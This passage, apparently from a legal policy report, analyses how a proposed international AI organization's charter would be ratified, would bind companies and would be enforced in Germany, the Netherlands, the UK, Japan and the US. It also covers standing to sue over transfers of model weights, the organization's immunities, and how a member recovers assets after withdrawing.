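The Dutch constitution is the most favorable of the four. Article 92 allows a treaty to confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on international institutions. Under Articles 93 and 94, an institution's decisions can bind everyone once the government has published them, and they override any conflicting Dutch statute. These provisions are in the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and Centre for International Law's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of the Netherlands*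 (2012).

The Dutch parliament normally has to approve a treaty first, but it can do so by staying silent for thirty days. One fifth of the members of either chamber, meaning 30 members of the lower house or 15 senators, can demand a bill instead. That many would surely do so for an agreement as important as the AI charter. If a treaty conflicts with the constitution, both chambers must approve it by two thirds of the votes cast, which is easier to reach than Germany's two thirds of all members. Conferring powers on an international body does not in itself conflict with the constitution, because Article 92 permits it.

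Dutch courts may not review whether a treaty or a statute is constitutional. A complaint like Stjerna's would therefore fail in the Netherlands, and parliament in effect decides for itself whether it needs the two-thirds majority.

The charter would still need different wording to bind Dutch companies, because a Dutch judge, like an American one, might read the training limit as a promise by the state alone. A clause starting "No person may train" would be much more likely to take direct effect. Prosecutors would also need a Dutch penalty provision before they could punish anyone.

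Suppose the clause had that wording and the board cut the limit when a Dutch developer had 28 days of training left. A decision ordinarily takes effect on the first day of the second month after publication, so one published on March 10 would bind from May 1, after the developer had finished. But the foreign minister can shorten this period, or notify particular people directly, which counts as publication for them. So few companies train models of this size that the minister could quickly notify them all.

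Aruba, Curaçao and St Maarten, which belong to the Kingdom of the Netherlands, can refuse to be bound by an economic agreement that they think would harm them. If the training limit counted as an economic agreement and Curaçao refused it, a company might move its chips there. In exceptional cases, the Dutch government can conclude a secret treaty without parliament's approval, but it must seek approval once the need for secrecy ends. This might suit an annex on data center security, but not rules that bind the public, which must be published.

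### The United Kingdom

British ministers can negotiate and ratify treaties without a vote in Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they must first put the text before both houses for 21 sitting days (days when both houses meet). The House of Commons can repeatedly block ratification for another 21 sitting days. The House of Lords can only make ministers explain why they are going ahead. The government can skip the waiting period if a minister considers the case exceptional.

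In practice this gives Parliament very little control. In Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the Lords committee that examines treaties, called the Commons' power to delay "more theoretical than real". He said governments tend not to allow time for a debate. His committee had just over three weeks to report on the agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. Ministers can also avoid the process by signing a non-binding document. Ministers say that they need flexibility in negotiations and that Parliament can examine any legislation needed to carry out a treaty, but Goldsmith answered that the policy is already fixed by the time Parliament sees that legislation.

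Parliament would pay even less attention to an AI organization's later decisions. The Act's definition of a treaty excludes decisions made under a treaty unless they amend or replace it (reproduced in *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice*, British Institute of International and Comparative Law and Centre for International Law, 2012). If the organization's board cut the training limit tenfold, ministers would not have to show Parliament the decision.

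The cut would not bind anyone in Britain, however, until Parliament legislated. In *Miller* (2017), the leading case, the UK Supreme Court ruled eight to three that ministers needed a statute before giving notice that Britain was leaving the EU. Ministers can usually make and end treaties on their own authority, but they cannot use that power to change domestic law, and leaving the EU would have removed rights that people held under that law. By the same reasoning, ministers could join the AI organization on their own authority but would need a statute to stop Google DeepMind, which is based in London, from training a model.

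The British Parliament could make the board's later decisions binding automatically, as it did with EU law in 1972. A British court would be very unlikely to strike down such a statute, since Parliament is not bound by any rule like the nondelegation doctrine. But Parliament can repeal any statute by simple majority, so the other founders would be relying more on British politics than on British law to keep the board's decisions binding.

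### Japan

The Japanese cabinet concludes treaties, but it must get the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament, either beforehand or, "depending on circumstances", afterwards. These rules are in Articles 61 and 73 of the constitution, reproduced in the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and Centre for International Law's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of Japan* (2012). The lower house prevails if the two houses disagree and a joint committee cannot settle the matter, or if the upper house takes no action within thirty days, not counting recesses. Japan's revised security treaty with the United States was approved under the thirty-day rule in 1960, without a vote in the upper house.

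Ordinary bills are harder to pass in Japan than treaties, because if the upper house rejects a bill, the lower house needs a two-thirds vote of the members present to override the rejection. A government with a narrow majority could therefore get the AI charter approved but fail to pass the law that enforces it. Japan would then breach the charter, much as the United States breached its obligations in Medellín's case.

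Japan's constitution requires the country to observe its treaties faithfully, but it has no clause on conferring powers on international bodies. It makes the Diet the "sole law-making organ of the State" and allows criminal penalties only under procedures set by law. Automatic changes to the training limit would be hard to reconcile with those provisions. Japan enforces UN sanctions through its own statutes, mainly one on foreign exchange and trade, and would probably enforce the board's decisions the same way. The Diet could let a ministry adopt new limits within a range, as Congress might.

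### Public property

A government may have the power to share authority with an organization but not to give it a data center. Germany's federal budget code generally permits the sale of public property only if the government no longer needs it, and only at full value unless the budget makes an exception. Japan's Public Finance Act forbids transferring or lending state property without fair payment unless a law allows it. Both governments would thus need much the same permission from their parliaments as an American president would need from Congress. They could argue that equity in the organization is fair payment, which would be easier to show if the members valued contributions at market prices.

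Britain is less strict about government gifts. Under long-standing Treasury rules, a department that wants to make a gift worth more than £300,000 does not need a statute, but it normally notifies the House of Commons and waits for objections.

| Country | Approval needed | Do later decisions bind directly? | Main constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary statute, or two thirds of both chambers if the charter is closely tied to the EU | Yes, if the treaty and the statute provide for it | The Constitutional Court finds the board's powers too vague |
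| Netherlands | Parliament, by two thirds of the votes cast if the charter conflicts with the constitution | Yes, after publication, if the wording covers everyone | Parliament disagrees about whether the two-thirds rule applies |
| United Kingdom | No vote, but 21 sitting days in which Parliament can object | Only if a statute says so | Ministers ratify before Parliament has changed the law |
| Japan | The Diet, with the lower house prevailing | Probably not | The Diet approves the charter but not the law to enforce it |

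### When the charter would take effect

Forethought's draft treaty has no provision on when it enters into force. Under the general rule of international law, it would then take effect only once every country that negotiated it had agreed to be bound, so any of the nine founders could delay it.

The patent court shows how long that can take. Its agreement needed 13 ratifications, including those of Germany, France and the United Kingdom, the three countries where the most European patents were in effect. Sixteen countries had ratified it by January 2020, but Germany had not. That July, Britain withdrew its ratification because of Brexit. The agreement took effect in June 2023, more than ten years after it was signed.

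Even a routine approval can take months. The British government put a treaty with the EU about Gibraltar before Parliament on July 14, 2026. Parliament went into recess two days later and again from mid-September, so the scrutiny period of 21 sitting days would not end until the third week of October, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle's *UK parliament commences formal treaty scrutiny, breaks included* (2026). The European Parliament was not likely to vote on the treaty until December.

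The AI charter could take effect sooner if only the United States and, say, five other founders had to ratify it. But a country that had not yet joined could keep training large models, and the first six might not accept that.

Countries can also apply a treaty provisionally, which means carrying it out before it enters into force. Britain and the EU did this with the Gibraltar treaty. The obligations are binding during this period. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified. But a country can usually stop at any time by telling the others that it does not intend to join.

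National law limits how far a government can apply a treaty before it enters into force. The Dutch government may not provisionally apply a treaty that conflicts with the constitution. If the treaty still needs parliament's approval, the government also may not apply any provision that conflicts with a statute. The British act restricts only ratification, so ministers could begin applying a treaty without waiting 21 sitting days, but under *Miller* they could not change domestic law. An American president could do only what existing statutes and the president's own powers allow.

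While they wait, the founders could still set up an office, choose sites for data centers and exchange safety research. They should not deliver any model weights until every necessary approval is final. If the German court voided Germany's approval three years later, the founders could close the office and sell the sites, but they could not reliably recall the weights.

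## Which courts can stop the transfer or reach the assets afterwards

American courts have much more power over a transfer before delivery than after it. Before delivery, a judge can forbid federal officials to send a model or its chips if someone with a right to sue asks in time. Afterwards, the assets belong to an organization that may be immune from lawsuits, searches and seizure, and the former owner can usually only claim money from the US government. The example charter has no clause on immunity or disputes, so American law would govern most of these questions.

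### Who can sue before delivery

A plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. Being a taxpayer is almost never enough. In the 1970s the government gave a former army hospital in Pennsylvania to a religious college for free. The Supreme Court held in *Valley Forge Christian College v. Americans United* (1982) that taxpayers could not challenge the gift, partly because the government made it under the Property Clause rather than the power to tax and spend. The same reasoning would apply to a gift of federal model weights.

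A developer clearly has standing to sue if the government takes its models without consent, but its shareholders may not. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a loan. A large shareholder sued, but a federal appeals court held in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, which had decided not to bring it. If OpenAI's board accepted a transfer, investors who objected could have the same problem.

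Lenders and suppliers can sue for compensation if the transfer makes their security worthless. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had liens on unfinished Navy boats, which gave them a right to recover their money from the boats' value. When the builder defaulted, the government took the boats, and the suppliers could not enforce their liens against government property. The Supreme Court held that the government therefore owed them compensation. A bank with a lien on a developer's chips could make the same argument if the chips went to an organization with legal immunity.

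Members of Congress usually can't sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six of them challenged a law that let the President cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court held that a loss of political power shared by every member was too abstract an injury. It left open the possibility of suits by legislators whose votes would have been enough to defeat a measure that took effect anyway. The next year, New York City and others who had lost money under the same law won a challenge to it. After *Raines*, individual members like those in *Edwards v. Carter* would very likely fail.

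The House as a whole has a better chance. It sued when President Trump moved money to build a border wall, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2020 that it had standing because the Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2021, after the dispute had ended. The House could argue that giving away property without a statute injures it in the same way, although under *Edwards* a treaty could transfer the property without the House's vote.

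The Comptroller General can sue when a president withholds money that Congress told the executive to spend. Thompson Grants' *Appeals Court Rules Only GAO Can Sue Against Funding Freezes* describes a 2025 ruling that left such a suit as the only remedy for a wholesale freeze on foreign aid. The Comptroller General has no matching power to sue when a president gives away too much.

To sue the federal government, a state needs an injury of its own, because it cannot sue just to protect its residents. Missouri had standing in the student loan case because a loan company it had created would have lost about $44 million a year. A state with a large data center might rely on lost tax revenue. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which lets the President grant immunities to qualifying organizations, exempts them only from property taxes imposed under acts of Congress, according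 to the U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*. But if the organization's charter also exempted it from state taxes, the state could point to a specific loss, as Wyoming did in 1992 over taxes on coal.

Competitors have a reasonable claim if the organization will sell AI services. In 1970 the Supreme Court let data-processing companies challenge a federal ruling that allowed banks to offer the same service. Anthropic could similarly argue that a rival with a free federal model would take its customers. It would also have to show that the property statute arguably protects its interests, which is harder because Congress wrote most disposal laws to protect the government.

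### Political questions

A plaintiff with standing can still lose if the judge decides that the dispute is a political question, meaning one for the political branches to resolve. The Supreme Court narrowed this doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had given Americans born in Jerusalem the right to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports, but the State Department refused to do it. Lower courts called this a political question. The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one, because judges ordinarily decide whether statutes are constitutional. The President won the case on the merits three years later.

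A judge should therefore be willing to decide whether a statute permits the delivery of a particular model, but not whether sharing it is good foreign policy. It is harder to predict how a judge would treat the claim that the charter had to be an Article II treaty. An appeals court called this a political question for NAFTA, but that was eleven years before *Zivotofsky*. Still, the Supreme Court has never overruled the Taiwan treaty case, in which four justices also declined to decide because they saw a political question.

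### An order or money

An owner's remedy depends largely on whether Congress authorized the taking. If it did, *Monsanto* generally bars courts from stopping the taking, because the owner can claim compensation later. The claim goes to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. That court can award billions of dollars, but it generally can't order an agency to keep a model or get one back.

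The Court of Federal Claims also cannot hear claims that depend on a treaty, and government lawyers might argue that a claim over the charter depends on one. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court saw no such obstacle to a takings claim, even though the dispute arose from an agreement with Iran. An AI statute should still confirm that owners can sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

If Congress did not authorize the taking, a federal district court can stop it, as one did in the steel seizure case. The justices in that case doubted that the companies could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure. Later courts have been more willing to award it when officials were doing their jobs but misread the law. An owner who lets an unlawful delivery go ahead still risks being too late for a court order to block it and having only a doubtful claim for compensation.

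### Thirteen minutes

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's steel seizure 55 days after he ordered it, and the companies could still take back their mills. Model weights could be transferred long before a court ruled, because copying a terabyte over a ten-gigabit connection takes about thirteen minutes.

A company that learns of a delivery in advance can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours and which normally lasts up to 14 days. To extend the ban while the case continues, the company must show, among other things, that it will probably win and that money could not repair the harm. Losing a trade secret often meets the second condition, but a competitor's lost sales are less likely to. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that such orders may go no further than the plaintiffs need, so an order OpenAI won to protect its weights would not stop the delivery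 of Anthropic's.

Officials may try to avoid an order by promising not to act. In 2026 a judge refused to block the Justice Department's "anti-weaponization" fund because the acting attorney general had said it would not go ahead, but warned the department not to "play possum" (CBS News, *Judge declines to halt "anti-weaponization fund" since Blanche says it's dead*). A judge in Virginia was less willing to rely on the promise and extended a block on the same fund (Roll Call, *Court extends block on ‘anti-weaponization’ fund*, 2026). Extending a block is much better suited to model weights, because a judge who relied on a broken promise could not undo the copying.

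A case can sometimes continue after the disputed material has been copied. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled on tapes that the Church of Scientology had tried to keep from the Internal Revenue Service, which had obtained copies while the appeal was pending. The justices unanimously held that the case could continue because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. A judge could similarly make another federal agency, such as the Commerce Department, delete its copy of a model, but could not enforce such an order against an immune organization's data center in Japan.

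Congress could reduce this problem by requiring thirty days' notice to the owner and any lenders before each delivery, and an automatic hold until a court rules on the first request for an order. The notice could be confidential for a classified model.

### Where immunity comes from

Immunity from suit stops plaintiffs from suing the organization. Immunity from search keeps police and other officials out of its buildings and files. Immunity from seizure protects its property even after it has lost a case. An organization can have one of these without the others.

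An international body's broadest immunity usually comes from its charter or a related treaty. The United Nations and the International Monetary Fund are immune from every form of legal process unless they expressly waive that immunity. But a treaty clause has to take effect in domestic law. Justice Breyer noted in a 2019 dissent that the United States did not join the UN's immunity convention until 1970, and that the UN had relied on the International Organizations Immunities Act (IOIA) in American courts until then.

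An agreement with the host country can add rules for a particular site. Under the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement, American officials need the secretary-general's consent to enter the New York headquarters on official business or serve legal papers there. A similar clause for a data center in Virginia would let the organization refuse entry to FBI agents.

As a fallback, the IOIA gives an organization the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. Its property is immune from search and confiscation "wherever located and by whomsoever held", and its archives are inviolable. The Act does not define archives, so the organization could argue that they include training records and even the weights. Employees are immune for official acts, but the Act does not mention contractors. The President can withhold some immunities from a particular organization, as presidents did for Interpol and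 Intelsat.

### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

The main case on the IOIA began with a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), a development bank based in Washington, lent the plant's owner $450 million in 2008 on condition that it follow an environmental plan. The IFC's own auditors later found that the owner had not followed the plan and that the IFC had supervised the project poorly. In 2015 local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC, alleging that coal dust, ash and hot water from the plant had damaged their surroundings.

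The IFC argued that it had the almost complete immunity foreign governments had in 1945, when Congress passed the IOIA. The State Department adopted a narrower theory of immunity in 1952, and the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 now lets people sue foreign governments over some commercial activities. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–1 against the IFC. The majority read the IOIA's phrase "same immunity" to mean that an organization has whatever immunity foreign governments have today.

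The executive branch had sided with the villagers in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Reversal*, so an AI organization can't count on the State Department to argue for complete immunity. Breyer, the only dissenter, worried that organizations that buy, sell and lend to carry out their missions would face lawsuits over their main work. The majority answered that a charter can always provide more immunity.

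The villagers still lost. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that the exception for commercial activity in the United States did not apply, because the core of the lawsuit was the conduct in India that had injured them. The judges relied on a case about an American who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. Selling the pass would have harmed no one without the accident, and the IFC's loan would likewise have harmed no one without the plant. Judge Randolph, who had written the methyl bromide ruling, added that general claims about decisions made in Washington were not enough. EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* had already predicted that the Supreme Court's ruling would lead to few, if any, successful suits.

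That prediction is less convincing for AI. The organization in the example charter would sell services much as private companies do, and half its compute would be in the United States. If it sold a hospital in Ohio access to a model running in Virginia, and the model's advice injured patients, the core of the case would be in the United States. If an Indian company ran a licensed copy and caused a blackout in Gujarat, the victims would probably lose as the villagers did, even if the board had approved the license in Washington. The exception can also cover acts abroad that have a direct effect in the United States.

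A former owner would have a harder time recovering the weights. Another exception in the 1976 statute covers property taken in violation of international law, but the Supreme Court held in 2021 that this exception does not apply when a country takes its own nationals' property. OpenAI therefore could not use it to sue the organization if the United States had taken the weights.

### The Board of Peace

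The IOIA applies only if the United States participates in the organization under a treaty, or under an act of Congress that authorizes or funds participation. The Board of Peace, the body President Trump set up for Gaza, may not qualify. *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (Executive Order 14375, 2026) grants it the IOIA's immunities. The order, dated January 16, states that the United States participates in the Board, but Trump did not sign the Board's charter until January 22. He never sent the charter to the Senate, and the order cites no statute except the IOIA.

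By contrast, the 2007 order granting immunities to ITER cited two statutes. Just Security points out that a 2015 order for the International Renewable Energy Agency also cited only the IOIA, so a missing citation does not prove that no statute exists. But when the Board's order appeared, no appropriations law passed since the start of Trump's current term had mentioned the Board. Its immunities therefore look doubtful, and the Board would have to defend them in court, which could be expensive even if it won.

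In March the State Department moved $1.25 billion to the Board of Peace from funds for disasters and peacekeeping, according to Mueller's *State Department sends $1.25B from other programs to Board of Peace* (2026). In April Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Prohibiting Expenditures for an Accountability-Circumventing Entity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would bar federal funding for the Board without specific authorization and deny it any immunities. In June a House member proposed banning the use of the 2027 foreign affairs budget to assist the Board (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to H.R. 8595*, 2026). Neither proposal seems to have become law by early December.

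No one seems to have tested the Board's immunities in court either. The nonprofit Democracy Forward has sued for records, including the legal advice behind the $1.25 billion payment, according to Law&Crime's *Court must force Trump admin to expose 'final legal advice'*. The suit might reveal how the administration justified the payment, but it would not recover the money.

An AI organization that a president joined without Congress would have the same weakness. If its IOIA status were invalid, creditors could pursue its American data centers much as they could any other debtor's property. Congress can remove the doubt by naming the organization in a statute, as it did for the European Space Agency and the African Union, neither of which the United States has joined.

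### Three claims against the same weights

Suppose that Congress has approved the example charter, and the organization has ordinary IOIA immunities and nothing more. Three parties want something from it:

- A newspaper that is suing another AI company subpoenas the organization's weights and training records as evidence.
- A developer claims that the organization's training method infringes its US patent.
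- A chip supplier that the organization owes $200 million asks a court to seize the weights.

| | Organization's data center in Virginia | Organization's data center in Japan | US contractor's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Probably fails without consent | Depends on Japanese law | Probably fails for the weights, but can reach the contractor's own records |
| Patent claim | Can probably go ahead if the organization sells access | Fails if all the training took place in Japan | Can go ahead against the contractor |
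| Seizure | Not before judgment, possibly afterwards | Needs a Japanese court | As in Virginia, because the organization still owns the weights |

The newspaper could argue that selling AI access is commercial. In 2019 a company owned by a foreign government had to obey an American grand jury subpoena because its activity was commercial. But the organization could reply that its archives are inviolable, and the IOIA has no commercial exception for archives. If a contractor holds the weights, they are still the organization's property "by whomsoever held", but the contractor's own emails and engineering notes are not the organization's property.

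The patent owner would do best to sue the contractor. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company that said it was acting for foreign governments. A company building models for an international organization would probably not get immunity either. If the contractor were working for the US government, the patent owner could not stop the work and could only claim compensation from the United States. The government could extend that protection by declaring that the contractor was working on its behalf, but the declaration would strengthen the argument that the board was running a federal program and needed federal appointments.

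The supplier cannot have a foreign government's property seized before judgment unless that government has explicitly agreed, and the same rule presumably protects the organization. After judgment, a creditor may be able to take property in the United States that the debtor used for the business activity that led to the debt. If the organization used the chips it hadn't paid for to run the model it was selling, the model's weights might qualify. If they did, a court would have to auction a frontier model.

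### What a careful drafter would require

Partner governments will want the organization to have broad immunity, because otherwise judges in one member country could second-guess the members' collective decisions. The IFC made this argument in *Jam*. But complete immunity would leave customers and suppliers with no remedy except the organization's goodwill. A reasonable charter would give the weights very strong protection and the organization's money much less.

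The waivers need precise wording. The IFC's charter has a clause about lawsuits against it, but the D.C. Circuit held that the clause did not waive immunity from the villagers' claims. ITER's founding agreement is a better guide on safety, since it requires the organization to follow French law on nuclear safety and environmental protection despite its immunities. A statute and charter for an AI organization should include at least the following:

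1. **Named status.** Congress names the organization and sets out its immunities, so that they don't depend on an executive order.
2. **Commercial claims.** The organization waives immunity from suits over its contracts, patents, and injuries caused by its services, and the charter specifies which courts can hear them.
3. **No seizure of weights.** Creditors can collect from insurance and a reserve account, but can never take or auction a model.
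4. **Evidence.** The organization must give courts relevant training records, with secret parts under seal. Experts can test a model on its premises, but no copy leaves.
5. **Inspection.** Safety inspectors from the host country can enter data centers at short notice, and the organization can't use its immunity from search to refuse them.
6. **Contractors.** Companies working for the organization get no immunity of their own. In June 2026 the Board of Peace was reportedly seeking protection in Gaza for its contractors as well as its officials, according to Kyrylenko (2026), in *Trump’s “Board of Peace” Wants Legal Immunity in Gaza*.
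7. **Staff.** Employees can take complaints to an independent tribunal, since national courts may refuse to hear them.
8. **Disputes between members.** Arbitrators decide them, and one arbitrator is always available to freeze the copying or release of a model within 24 hours. The organization's engineers must obey the freeze even if a majority of the board wants to go ahead.

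## Getting the assets back after withdrawal

A country that leaves an international organization no longer has to take part or make new commitments, but it does not automatically get back what it has given, because under the general law of treaties withdrawal does not undo earlier transfers of ownership. If the United States gave the example charter's organization title to a data center and then left, the organization would still own the data center unless the charter or the deed of gift provided otherwise. The draft charter has no such provision. With good exit clauses, the United States could recover most of the hardware on its own soil and be paid for its equity, but it could not recover exclusive control of a model that other countries had copied.

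### Who can take the United States out

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In the nineteenth century, presidents usually ended treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate. In the twentieth, they mostly ended them alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end the Taiwan defense treaty alone. The trial judge ruled that he could not do this, and the appeals court ruled that he could. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question. Justice Powell thought only that the members had sued too early, because Congress itself had not formally objected. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide.

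In 2023 Congress barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and from spending federal money on withdrawal. This seems to be the first American law to forbid a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally.

The Justice Department had already rejected the idea behind the NATO law. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) that the President could ignore this requirement, because Congress may not regulate a decision to leave a treaty. Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* points out that the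 NATO law would be unconstitutional by the same reasoning, but no court has settled the question.

Presidents also claim the power to withdraw from agreements that Congress approved by statute. President Ford gave notice to leave the International Labour Organization in 1975, and President Reagan did the same with UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, in 1983. Congress had approved membership of both by statute, but neither president asked Congress first. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) relied on these examples to argue that when Congress approves an agreement with an exit clause and does not limit the clause, the President may use it.

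That argument is fairly strong, but it fits the example charter badly, because the charter has no exit clause for Congress to approve. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the country must give twelve months' notice. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. The other founders could argue that nobody may leave until a permanent arrangement replaces the charter, which might not happen until 2045.

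Congress can protect its role by restricting withdrawal in the statute that approves the charter. It should also authorize the House or the Senate to sue. An early version of the NATO law included a procedure for such suits, but the final version dropped it. Finding a plaintiff with standing may now be harder than persuading a judge that the question is legal rather than political.

Leaving the charter would not repeal the statute implementing it. American developers could still face prison for exceeding 10^27 FLOP, even though the United States no longer had any duty to limit them. The statute that approved NAFTA dealt with this by listing the sections that would lapse if a country left. An AI statute should do the same and end all authority to deliver more assets on the day the President gives notice of withdrawal.

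### The 66 withdrawals of January 2026

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), cites the President's authority under the Constitution and laws in general, but no particular statute. Neither ITER nor the IAEA is on the list.

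The order was less drastic than the number 66 makes it sound. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, explains in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that most of the 66 are informal groups or offices inside the UN, and that the United States has no separate membership in most of the UN bodies. For those bodies, the order defines withdrawal as no longer taking part or paying, as far as the law permits. The order also did not end any membership by itself. The United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal from the UN climate convention on February 27, 2026, and will leave a year later, according to the United Nations (2026).

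The 66 bodies had received less than 3% of what the United States gave international organizations in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026). The United States owes more to the UN itself, which it is not leaving. In April, Schaefer (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* that the administration had withheld most payments to the UN system and that the country owed about $4 billion, though it disputes part of this. The United States had paid $160 million toward its regular budget arrears and $684 million for peacekeeping. In August the administration told Congress that it would pay another $725 million, according to Dragu's *U.S. Keeps UN Afloat With $725 Million Payment* (2026).

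The order included no request for the return of past contributions. Experts told Carbon Pulse (*US cedes capital stewardship, energy diplomacy to other nations*, 2026) that by leaving the climate convention, the United States would lose its say over billions of dollars it had already contributed.

The unpaid UN dues are probably more worrying for the other founders of an AI organization than the list of 66, because they show that a president can stop paying without withdrawing. A charter should therefore let the organization deduct unpaid contributions from a member's equity without waiting for that member to withdraw.

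### What other organizations give a leaving member

Any ITER member except the European Union, which hosts the project, has been able to withdraw since the agreement's tenth anniversary in October 2017. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. The member still owes its full contribution to construction, and if it leaves after the reactor has started operating, it also owes a share of the cost of dismantling the reactor. If the United States gave notice in December 2026, its withdrawal would take effect at the end of 2027. It would still owe parts expected to cost about $3 billion, and the parts it had already delivered would stay in France.

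CERN's member states can also leave at the end of the financial year after they give notice. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The founding convention does not provide for a refund, and if CERN closed, any surplus would go only to the countries still members at the time. These rules do not apply to the United States, which is not a member.

Intelsat treated a leaving member more like a departing business partner, paying it for its share but giving it no satellites. Under the terms that took effect in 1973, a member could leave on three months' notice. Intelsat then valued the member's investment share, subtracted what the member owed, including its part of contracts already approved, and paid the rest over time.

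In 2001 Intelsat's members instead moved the satellites to a private company and exchanged their investment shares for shares in it, which they could later sell. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept serving poorer countries. Members of an AI organization could do the same, but they would be selling control of its models along with the right to its profits.

Britain's departure from Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, is the best example of property changing hands on exit. Euratom formally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civilian programs, although the companies and governments that hold the material may use it without limit. Britain left in January 2020, but the ownership rules applied until the end of that year. Under the withdrawal agreement, Euratom then lost its title to the material in Britain, and ownership generally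 passed to whoever already had the right to use it. Britain also took over Euratom's inspection equipment at British sites, but had to pay the value recorded in the EU's accounts.

| Organization | What a leaving member still owes | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| ITER | Its full share of construction, and of dismantling if the reactor is operating | Nothing |
| CERN (member states) | Contributions until the exit date | Nothing |
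| Intelsat, from 1973 | Its part of contracts already approved | The value of its investment share, paid over time |
| Euratom (Britain) | Its share of earlier EU commitments | Title to nuclear material in Britain; inspection equipment at a price |

Britain's case was easy because the material was already in Britain and Euratom's ownership was mostly a formality. Chips on American soil would also already be in the country if the United States withdrew. But the organization in the example charter would use and control its chips, so the other founders would expect to be paid for them.

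### Clauses that bring property back

The simplest protection is to lend hardware instead of giving it. The United States then still owns the chips, and its right to get them back does not depend on how much the organization thinks they are worth. The loan agreement should list the chips' serial numbers, end automatically when the United States leaves the organization, and allow American officials to enter the building and collect the chips.

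A reversion clause gives the government back its title to donated property if a particular event happens. Such clauses are common in domestic gifts of federal land, which the recipient may have to use for an agreed purpose for decades. Under an AI charter, American chips could revert to the United States if the organization used them for military work. The other founders would be less willing to accept a clause that took effect whenever the United States chose to leave, since such a gift would be little better than a loan. They might agree if the United States had to give a year's notice and let the organization finish any training run already under way.

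If the organization bought the chips itself, a purchase option is fairer. The UN's 1947 headquarters agreement provides a model. If the UN moved its seat out of the headquarters district in New York, the United States could require it to sell its land and buildings there to the US at fair value, and arbitrators would set the price if the two sides disagreed. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, so an AI statute should set some aside in advance.

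A departing member's equity also has to be priced, and existing organizations do this differently. The World Bank buys back a departing country's shares at the value shown in the Bank's accounts. The European Investment Bank is returning the €3.5 billion that Britain paid in, spread over twelve years. It is not paying out Britain's share of the accumulated profits, which a House of Lords committee put at €7.6 billion. A member that expected the AI organization to become very profitable would not want either rule.

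In escrow, a neutral party holds an asset and releases it only on agreed conditions. The neutral party could hold a cash reserve for paying departing members, or one founder's part of the encrypted weights. Escrow can do little about a copy of the weights that someone else already has.

Finally, the country hosting a data center controls the roads and usually the electricity supply. The organization can hardly remove 100,000 chips without the host's cooperation, which gives the host a strong bargaining position but no right to the property. The other founders' off switches would weaken that position slightly, since they could make the chips useless to the host during negotiations.

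### Seizing what is on American soil

If the charter has none of these clauses but protects the organization's property from seizure, the United States would probably violate it by seizing the organization's American data centers. Withdrawing first would not necessarily help, because the organization's existing property rights would survive.

American law could still allow the seizure, since a later statute can override a treaty in domestic law, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes. But the statute must make clear that Congress intends to override the treaty. In 1987 Congress banned offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the United States, and the Justice Department tried to close the PLO's mission to the UN in New York. A federal judge refused to order the closure in 1988 because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to override the UN headquarters agreement. A statute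 authorizing the seizure of AI assets should therefore name the organization, list the data centers, and state that it applies despite the charter and any immunity.

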